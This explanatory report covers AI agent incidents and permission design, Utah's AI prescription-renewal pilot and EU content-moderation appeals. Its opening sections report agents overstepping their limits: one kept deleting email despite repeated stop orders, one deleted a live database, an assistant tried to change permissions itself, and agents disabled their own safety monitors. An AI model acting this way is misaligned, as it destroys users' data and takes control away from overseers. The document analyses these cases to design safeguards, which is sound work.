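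In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact, or shorten, the conversation, and she believes this removed her instruction.

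In a screenshot described by Willison, Yue tells the agent "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old messages. Yue stopped the agent using the computer it was running on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

The evidence comes from Yue's own posts, and AIChief reports that TechCrunch could not independently verify exactly what happened. Yue was also unsure of the full explanation. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a post in which she said she might have missed one.

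Whatever the cause, the instruction to wait and the order to stop both failed because they were text for the model to interpret. A credential that allowed reading but not deleting would have replaced the instruction to wait, and the agent could still have made its suggestions. An override that ends the program or cancels its credential would have replaced the order to stop. Yue had such an override, but it was on another machine, and she had to get to it while the agent was still working.

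### Training a model to stay within its task

Developers try to make instructions more reliable by training models to follow them as the user intended. They write a document describing how a model should behave, use it to produce and grade example responses, and train the model towards the responses that score well.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Text in a web page, a file or a tool's output has no authority by default, so an emailed command to delete everything doesn't count as an instruction. Under provisions added in September 2025 for longer autonomous work, the model should keep to an agreed scope, which includes the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points where it must stop for approval. It should also limit side effects,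 especially those that are hard to reverse.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 has a similar structure. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from *operators* (businesses that build products on Claude) and from users, and it treats instructions inside documents or search results as information. Stopping to ask can waste a lot of time on a long task, so the constitution encourages Claude to keep working where it can make its choices clear and reversible. It says Claude should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. It also warns Claude against concluding too readily that a safeguard doesn't apply, and says it is better to report that the task can't be done as specified than to work around the safeguard.

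Deleting Lemkin's database would have violated both documents. A model trained on such provisions might also have handled Yue's inbox better. Compaction removed her instruction from the conversation, but it doesn't undo training, so the model would still have a general habit of asking before a mass deletion.

Training does not guarantee that habit. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal. The following month, OpenAI reported that agents on internal coding jobs had weakened their own safety monitoring, in some cases after reading ordinary instructions as permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

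Rare violations add up over many tasks, just as the misses of Claude Code's classifier add up over repeated attempts. If a model obeys a prohibition 99.9% of the time when breaking it would help finish the task, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 independent occasions is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A platform with many customers could reach 1,000 such occasions quickly. Better training would lower the probability, but a credential that can't delete live data removes this particular risk.

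### A grant for one action

The usual way to limit an agent's credentials is to give it a narrow role, such as read-only access. A stricter method gives it permission for one action on one resource, and that permission expires if the agent doesn't use it. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, describes this method in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*.

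His team was testing an assistant that files requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions itself. If it had been using a shared administrator account, the change would probably have gone through, and the log would have shown only that an administrator made the change. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to misuse that authority.

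Vuppala's design relies on two extensions of OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program access another service with a limited token instead of the user's password. With *OAuth Token Exchange*, the agent presents proof of the user's identity and its own, and receives a token that names both, so the service can tell the agent's actions from the user's. With *Rich Authorization Requests*, the agent can request a token for a specific action on a specific resource, such as viewing one dashboard, whereas an ordinary OAuth request might name only a broad category such as "dashboards".

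Vuppala follows a hypothetical employee, Emily, who needs to view a dashboard for a client called Acme before a meeting the next day.

1. Emily signs in and asks the agent to get her access. The agent looks in a catalogue that lists only the dashboards she is allowed to know about. If two match, it asks her which she means.
2. A policy check confirms that she works on the Acme account and may request viewing access.
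3. The agent shows her the exact request and she confirms it. For a riskier request, she would have to use something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a fingerprint.
4. The system records a grant that names the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and the single permitted action, which is to submit one request for viewing access.
5. The request system compares the agent's submission with the grant and accepts it once. If the reply gets lost and the agent tries again, it receives the original tracking number and no second request is created.
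6. Emily mentions that the dashboard's owner is away and asks the agent to let her in directly. The agent tries, but its credential only allows it to check access, so the application refuses. The refusal goes into a log that the agent can't edit.
7. The designated approver, or a backup, accepts the request. A separate service reads the details from the record and checks that Emily still works on the account and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. It then grants the access.
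8. The agent checks whether Emily can actually open the dashboard. If she can, it sends her the link, and otherwise it tells her what is still blocking her.

In step 6 the agent makes the same mistake as in the original test, but the mistake does no harm because the agent never holds the credential that could change Emily's access. Her confirmation in step 3 doesn't let the agent change it either, since she approved only submitting a request and cannot approve the access itself.

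The same method would have worked for Lemkin's database. If he had wanted to remove a faulty test table, he could have approved a grant to delete that table from the development database once within ten minutes. A command to delete the executives' records would have been rejected because it named a different table and didn't match the grant. Most databases don't check grants of this kind, so Replit would have needed a gateway between the agent and the data to check them.

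The article describes one practitioner's design and reports no measurements. The main drawback is probably the number of confirmations, since approval fatigue would return if every command needed its own grant. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) adds that passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Single-action grants therefore make most sense for a few serious actions, such as deleting data or changing permissions, with a narrow standing role for routine work.

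### When every step is permitted

Huang objects that all such controls work at the wrong level, because they check single operations, while people authorise a task and the harm appears in the combined result. A user might approve 47 operations in a row without knowing where they lead. On this view, better permissions for each operation improve the record of how the damage happened but don't prevent it.

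The Replit and AWS incidents are poor examples of this. Huang attributes the Replit deletion to many plausible steps that nobody challenged, but permissions could have specifically excluded the destructive step, since no task required the agent to delete live customer records. The same is true of deleting a live AWS environment.

The objection is stronger when no single step is harmful. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage costs. The agent deletes old backups and later merges duplicate customer records. Its permissions allow both operations, but if it merges the wrong records, the company can't restore them because the backups are gone. The company would not have approved the two operations together.

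*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) traces the problem to the design of ordinary permission systems, which check each request without any record of earlier ones. It proposes a check that takes the whole session into account. For example, the check could stop an agent that has read confidential files from sending anything outside the company for the rest of the session, even though the agent is normally allowed to send messages. It could also narrow the agent's permissions, ask a person or roll back an action, whereas an ordinary system can only allow or refuse a request.

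Tallam also deals with authority that passes from one agent to another. If a person delegates to one agent, which delegates to a second, the second should be able to do only what everyone in the chain may do. Writing A₁, A₂ and A₃ for the three sets of permitted actions, its authority is

**A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃**

Suppose the person may read, edit and delete records, the first agent may read and edit, and the second agent's account may read and delete. Only reading is allowed to all three, so the second agent can't delete anything, even though the person and the agent's own account both have permission to. AWS, by contrast, gave its tools all of the operator's permissions. A test implementation of Tallam's rules narrowed authority correctly in every trial and made each decision in millionths of a second, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents.

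A session check catches only the combinations that someone thought to forbid. Limits on totals can help with the rest. If an agent could delete at most 20 live records an hour, removing 1,206 would take it about 60 hours, which gives people time to notice. The limit would still allow deletions that didn't serve the user's purpose.

Huang would prefer to check the outcome, and cites a Google DeepMind framework under which nobody should delegate a task unless software can verify the result. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude most of what people want from agents, including Yue's request for suggestions about her inbox. A partial check is more practical. Before publishing a new version, Replit could test the change on its temporary copy, compare the number of records before and after, and stop if more than 1% of live records would disappear. This would catch a catastrophic deletion, even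 though it doesn't define what makes an application good.

Instructions remain necessary because only they can express what the user is trying to achieve. Yue's agent could not have learned from any permission which emails she no longer needed. But an instruction works only through the model's interpretation of it, so it can't stop a harmful operation when that interpretation is wrong.

### What each layer can enforce

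| Layer | What it can enforce | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nothing by itself. It gives the model the user's purpose and wishes. | Anything, if the model misreads, loses or disregards it |
| Training | No fixed limit. It makes violations less likely in every task. | Occasional violations, especially over many tasks |
| Separate identity with a narrow role | Keeps the agent out of systems and actions it doesn't need | Misuse of whatever the role allows |
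| Single-action grant | One action on one resource before a deadline | A harmful action that a person approved |
| Session check | Totals, and combinations that someone has forbidden | Combinations that nobody foresaw |
| Outcome check | Measurable conditions, such as the number of records that must remain | Harm that the condition doesn't measure |
| Backup outside the agent's reach | Recovery of deleted data | Leaked data, sent emails and time lost to an outage |

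Not everyone can use all of these layers. Lemkin could write instructions, and he had a backup, though he had been told it did not exist. Only Replit could separate the databases or narrow the agent's credentials, and its customers include people who can't program and would not know to ask for either. A platform that sells to them has to set those limits by default. Amazon's engineers could have set the limits themselves, but a busy engineer may give an agent her own access because that is the quickest way to get the work done. The mandatory peer review addresses that weakness.

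## Utah's AI prescription renewals and authority granted in stages

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. It was the first US programme to let an AI legally take part in such decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). A physician checks every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, but the state's agreement with Doctronic allows physicians to move to checking renewals afterwards, and then to checking only a sample. Utah wrote down these stages in advance, whereas Google planned to widen its cooling AI's range as the technology matured. The evidence Utah requires for each stage can reveal common errors but will probably miss rare ones.

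### What the AI may renew

Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such a rule for a limited trial if the profession's regulator agrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) waives the rule for one company, Doctronic, and one task, renewing prescriptions. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

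The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. The list includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list also leaves out injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The Office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and a headache remedy containing the sedative butalbital.

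A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. If the AI can't match the two, it tells her that it can't help.
2. The AI looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs. If a newer prescription has a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
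4. If her answers satisfy clinical guidelines, the AI recommends renewal. It must pass the case to a physician if the answers conflict, the case is complex or something suggests a complication from the drug.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and must see a clinician in person or by video after a limited number of renewals. Pharmacists can tell when a renewal came from an AI and can refer any such renewal to a physician. That physician works for Doctronic, not for the practice that first prescribed the drug, though a pharmacist can ask Doctronic for the original prescriber's details.

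### Who is liable

The agreement protects Doctronic only from action by the state's licensing division. An injured patient can still sue, and Doctronic has to cover any claims against the state offices that signed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and companies in the programme must carry insurance or set aside money to cover their AI's errors.

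The physician's responsibility is less clear than this suggests. The Office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched", but in the agreement, the licensing division gives up several disciplinary powers over a clinician who is merely the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. A physician who reviews a renewal presumably does more than that, so the waiver will matter most once physicians stop reviewing every case, when the named prescriber may never have seen the request.

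Doctronic's terms of service also disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a price of $4 per renewal, so a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. In May 2026 the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Even without those terms, the law is unsettled. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI bears the responsibility that a signing doctor normally would.

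### The three phases

The signed agreement sets out the following phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | How often the AI approves, how often physicians agree, and how often the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
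| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

The signed agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take, but Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that physicians would review 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The two differ because the Office has since changed the agreement, according to its FAQ. A group of medications now becomes eligible for phase two only after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within that group. If the groups match the nine drug classes on the original list, the whole list would need 2,250 reviewed prescriptions.

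After a group reaches 250, the Office must still approve its move to the next stage. The Office considers the measures in the table, but the agreement sets no pass mark for any of them. By contrast, Utah's agreement with Legion Health, another company whose AI renews prescriptions, requires physicians to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Without a pass mark set in advance, the Office can decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results, when the company and the state have both invested in the pilot.

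Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, also describes physicians approving every recommendation. The agreement's first 12 months ended that month, and the Office must decide whether to extend it.

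### The first five months

Utah published results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations, and they considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For 1,000 requests, these percentages would give the following numbers.

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
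|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

The 65 cases matter most for safety, because in phase two those renewals would go to the pharmacy before any physician saw them. The reviewers in these cases wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, but did not necessarily think the renewal was wrong, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to then as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

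When the first physician did not approve a renewal that the AI had recommended, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, a figure that also circulates. The second physicians therefore agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases (6 of the 9 percentage points).

This method can only raise the agreement rate, because second physicians didn't review the renewals that the first physician approved. If they had questioned 5% of those, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations (0.91 × 0.95). The 91% better reflects how often one physician agrees with the AI. Neither figure would meet the standard that Utah set for Legion, although Legion's agreement with the state may count requests for more information differently.

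The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They had professional reasons to be careful, but their employer wants the pilot to advance. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a kidney problem, or the patient forgot to mention one, the physician could make the same mistake as the AI and approve the renewal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is reasonable evidence that the AI's judgement falls within the normal range for physicians, but it doesn't rule out errors caused by missing information.

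Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The precision of the 91% figure depends heavily on that number. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 94% if physicians reviewed 250 recommended renewals, but from about 80% to 96% if they reviewed 50.

The state has begun an independent review but has not reported any findings. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances.

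The earlier evidence was even weaker. Doctronic's application cited a study its own staff did of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

### What 250 cases can show

Suppose that physicians review n renewals and find no serious error. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

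**p ≈ 3 / n**

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 250 cases, the limit is 3 / 250, or 1.2%. If the AI later handled 100,000 renewals a year, a 1.2% rate would mean 1,200 serious errors a year.

The same arithmetic applies to detecting rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, the probability that 250 cases include at least one such error is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%.

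| Cases with no serious error | Error rate could still be | Chance of having seen a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

These figures assume that physicians recognise every error. If they notice only half, perhaps because they have begun to approve by habit, like the testers in Anthropic's study, the 22% falls to about 12%, and the limit after 250 clean cases doubles to 2.4%.

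Counting cases separately for each medication group provides much stronger evidence. Suppose 2% of the first 250 patients took blood thinners. Under the original rule, the AI could have moved to phase two for those drugs after only five cases, and five cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 45%. The new rule requires 250 blood thinner cases. A rarely used drug in a large group could still advance with almost no evidence about that drug.

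Whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable depends on what the review costs and what it prevents. The calculation for Claude Code's permission prompts also applies here. If a physician's review costs $5 and catches 80% of serious errors, and each serious error costs $20,000, the review pays for itself when more than one renewal in 3,200 has a serious error (5 / (0.8 × 20,000)). By the rule of three, it would take about 9,600 renewals without a serious error to show that the rate is lower than this. The dollar figures are invented, but with any plausible figures, 250 cases are far too few to justify dropping the review.

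In phase two, a physician still checks every renewal, but only after it is issued. If she does so the next day, she can call the patient before he has taken many tablets. The delay probably does almost no harm with a cholesterol drug, but a few days can matter with a blood thinner. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews, and it should, because the case for moving to phase two depends on how quickly someone can correct a mistake.

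The step to phase three is much bigger, since at least 90% of renewals would then go out without a physician ever checking them. If the AI handled 10,000 renewals a month and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious error, a 5% sample would have about a 39% chance of including any of the roughly ten errors. Over several months the sample would probably reveal a problem, but most of the affected patients would have to discover the errors in their own prescriptions themselves.

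### Changes to the AI after it has passed

The evidence also applies only to the system that physicians reviewed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that reviewers have found some escalations overcautious. The newly approved cases would be ones the AI previously escalated as doubtful, so its record on easier cases is a poor guide to how well it will handle them. The company also hopes to add drugs, including injectables. Mello warns of such "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after adoption without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

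The agreement requires written approval to change Doctronic's plan, and the Office can end the pilot at any time. But it doesn't automatically return the AI to phase one after a major update or an injury. Utah's newer pilots have such a rule. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises several, including one authorised in October 2026 that lets Nolla Health's AI prescribe certain acne creams to new patients. In that pilot, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and the AI returns to full physician review. Two physicians must approve each of the AI's first prescriptions, and it needs at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases before it can apply to advance. Doctronic's agreement would be better with the same provisions.

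### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after the state had agreed to it. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* quotes their clinical argument that a renewal is a medical decision, not paperwork, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the drug still works. Without that check, they argued, patients may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

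Mello adds that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other care. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of her article, also criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation, though the state has since begun such an evaluation.

The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. It added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the AI must make the checks the board listed, and that the board's role is advisory. It invited the board to examine the results, and the two sides have since set up a working group.

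The reply is convincing about phase one. A patient whose renewal needs a physician's approval is at little more risk than one whose doctor works through a queue of requests. But the state's main reason for continuing will no longer apply once the pilot reaches phase two, and by then the board will need a different answer. The American College of Physicians (ACP) focuses its objection on that transition, opposing any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe and effective.

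Reviewing AI renewals too cautiously could also harm patients. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. An AI renewal might keep someone on a blood pressure drug during a two-month wait for an appointment, but how often this happens in Utah is unknown. About three months into the pilot, the Office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It would be better to collect them during phase one, since the decision to relax the review depends on the harm it causes patients as well as the harm it prevents.

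### Whether the AI should see patients' records

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not her kidney function, her latest diagnosis or a specialist's note telling her to stop. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain her medical record as well. It compares three options:

- **A hard requirement.** The AI may renew only if it can retrieve the record or the patient accepts a free video appointment.
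- **A soft requirement.** Doctronic must recommend one or the other on the first or second visit. If the patient declines, it records why and may still renew.
- **No change.**

The Office recommends the soft requirement. A hard one would make access more difficult for people without a regular doctor, who may have no record to retrieve and would then need the video appointment. By one estimate, this group includes about 22% of Utah adults, and they may benefit most from the pilot. The Office also argues that ordinary practice is no stricter. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, from their own dispensing records, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen.

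The memorandum concedes an important weakness in this comparison. A pharmacist or emergency doctor can at least see the patient, and past records are most useful in long-term treatment. An emergency refill also only covers a gap, while the AI can renew a prescription more than once, for up to 90 days each time.

The Office also argues that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memorandum itself names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and the list includes both. The AI asks whether the patient has had the appropriate tests, but it has to rely on her answer.

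The Office proposes stricter conditions for some higher-risk drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent decline in neurological function, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, a physician would see the patient at about day 90, and current laboratory results would have to be on file. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

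This is a sensible way to divide the list, because it requires records only for drugs where a missing test result could do serious harm. Extending the requirement to metformin and similar drugs would exclude few patients who are receiving proper care, since they should already have had the tests. A patient who hasn't had them needs a test more than continued automatic renewals, and a single 30-day renewal would give her time to get one.

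### Relaxing approvals for other AI agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research, proposes a similar approach for AI agents in general, in which people relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. As in Utah, requiring approval at first limits people's exposure to errors that nobody has measured, and relaxing the requirement later avoids wasting their attention.

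Utah's pilot has an easier version of the problem than coding agents do, because a renewal is a narrow task with a fixed list of drugs, and a physician can judge each renewal separately. A coding agent might complete 3,000 commands in a few days, but if 2,990 of them only read or edited files, just ten did anything dangerous, such as changing a live database. Ten commands without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26%, whereas 3,000 could rule out a rate above one in 1,000. Commands within one project also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

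People should therefore expand an agent's authority separately for each kind of action, as Utah now does for each group of drugs. An agent may never build enough of a record on actions that are rare and hard to undo, so a person may have to keep approving them.

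## Automated removal of posts in the EU and the right to appeal

Eight large social media platforms reported taking nearly 800 million actions on their own initiative in the European Union in the second half of 2025, against posts, accounts and advertisements that broke their rules. Software made or helped make a large share of these decisions. A platform's software can remove a post before anyone at the company has seen it, whereas in Utah a physician still checks every AI prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, relies mainly on safeguards that apply after a removal. The platform must explain the removal, and the user can complain to the platform, to an outside body and to a court. Platforms reverse millions of decisions a year after complaints, but complaints reveal little about wrongful removals that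 nobody contests. A platform can also disregard the outside body's decision.

### One post, from removal to court

Suppose a pharmacist in Lyon posts a photograph of counterfeit painkillers to warn people about them, and a platform's software removes it as an attempt to sell drugs. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the platform must send her a *statement of reasons* by the time the removal takes effect. The statement must give the facts behind the decision and the law or rule the platform says the post broke. It must also disclose whether software detected the post or made the decision, and explain how to contest it. The platform sends a copy without personal data to a public database.

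The pharmacist then has three ways to challenge the removal.

| Route | Who decides | Time allowed | Cost to the user | Does the decision bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | The platform, but not by software alone | At least six months to complain; the platform must respond "in a timely manner" | None | Yes, because it is the platform's own decision |
| Outside dispute body (Article 21) | A certified body that the user chooses | Normally 90 days for a decision, or up to 180 in very complex cases | None, or a nominal fee | No |
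| Court | A judge | Depends on national procedure | Depends on national rules | Yes |

A user whose post is removed can go to an outside body without first complaining to the platform, and can go to court at any stage. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) counts nine certified bodies in eight EU countries. If the body sides with the user, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses owes the platform nothing unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The platform must engage with the process in good faith, but it does not have to restore the post.

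Under the DSA, someone who reported a post that the platform then left up can use the same routes. Small companies are exempt from the duties in Articles 20 to 23.

Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise complaint decisions, but it doesn't specify how much a person must do. A reviewer who confirms the software's verdict in two seconds might satisfy the wording, but hardly the purpose. TikTok's figures suggest that its moderators could spend longer on each complaint. The platform handled 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, blogger Kieran Maynard's count from the platforms' standardised reports. Staffing figures from Social Media Today imply that TikTok had about 3,670 moderators for the EU during that period. If they had done nothing else, each would have handled about 34 complaints per working day, or one every 14 minutes.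 They also review posts that software flags or users report, so the actual time per complaint must be shorter.

### Who can get a post removed

Software flagged the pharmacist's post, but people can also start the removal process. Courts and national authorities can order a platform to act against illegal content, and under Article 16 anyone can send the platform a notice about content they consider illegal.

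Article 22 requires platforms to handle notices from *trusted flaggers* first when the notices fall within the flagger's field of expertise. Trusted flaggers are organisations that are independent of the platforms and have expertise in a particular kind of illegal content, such as online fraud. The platform still decides whether to remove the post. A national regulator grants trusted flagger status and can withdraw it if a flagger's notices are often inaccurate.

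*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the reports of eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Their figures add up to the following totals.

| What led to the action | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| The platform's own initiative, under its terms and conditions | 794 million |
| An ordinary notice of illegal content | 1.15 million |
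| A notice from a trusted flagger | 3,487 |

Trusted flaggers account for only about one action in 228,000, though they may matter a great deal for the worst content. In practice, the rules that matter most are the platforms' own terms, which platforms were enforcing in 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

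People can abuse both notices and complaints, as when a group reports an opponent's posts until one comes down or a spammer contests every removal. Article 23 therefore requires platforms to stop processing notices or complaints, for a reasonable period, from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn them first, and it must consider how many of the person's submissions were unfounded, what share of the total that was, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. Users who frequently post manifestly illegal content face suspension from the service.

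Platforms use this power unevenly. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, but only 438 for unfounded notices. YouTube alone imposed 1.52 million of the suspensions for complaints. It rejected about 6.3 million complaints in the same period, or about four per suspension even if all of them came from suspended users. That is a low threshold for "frequently", unless the count leaves out complaints that YouTube refused to process. Suspended users lose their free internal remedy, and YouTube loses its cheapest way to discover that it was wrong about them.

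### How much of the work software does

TikTok removed about 112 million posts in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million, 94.1% of them automatically. Its EU moderation staff fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

For other platforms, the two official sources are often inconsistent. One is the public database, which received 630 million statements of reasons from the eight platforms in the second half of 2025. The other is the reports that platforms publish every six months, which have had a common format since July 2025. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as manual, even though it reported making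 almost every decision on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, but the database contains only 170,000.

A single figure for the share of EU removals made by software would therefore depend as much on how platforms report their decisions as on how they make them. The gaps also make the statement of reasons less reliable as evidence. If a platform labels an automated decision as manual, the pharmacist may believe that a person has already considered her post and see little point in complaining.

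### What a reversal rate measures

In the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through internal complaints, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the Commission. For the second half of 2025, Maynard finds a reversal rate of 39.1%, or 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes. Counting them would lower the rate of known reversals to 28%.

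None of these percentages measures the share of all removals that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 1% of the removals, and the platform reverses 30% of those. It has found 3,000 errors among the 10,000 appealed removals but has learned nothing about the other 990,000. The complaint statistics would be the same whether 0.5% of those were wrong, which would mean 4,950 more errors, or 10%, which would mean 99,000.

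Someone who knows that her post was harmless has more reason to contest its removal than someone who was selling drugs, so the reversal rate probably overstates the error rate among all removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) is consistent with this, estimating that about one in ten of the company's removals worldwide was a mistake, though it does not explain how Meta arrived at the figure. In the EU, most of the largest social platforms reversed their decisions in 30% to 46% of complaints. But the number of reversals understates the number of errors, because many people whose posts were wrongly removed never complain. They may not know that they can, or the post may no longer matter by the time they find out.

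A reversal doesn't always correct an error. The online retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of complaints, possibly because sellers supplied documents that had been missing. YouTube reversed 9.6%, which could mean that its removals are accurate, that it receives many hopeless complaints, or that its reviewers are reluctant to overrule the software. A platform could also lower its reversal rate by rejecting more complaints.

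Two other measures describe the software better:

**precision = correct removals / all removals**

**recall = correct removals / all posts that should have been removed**

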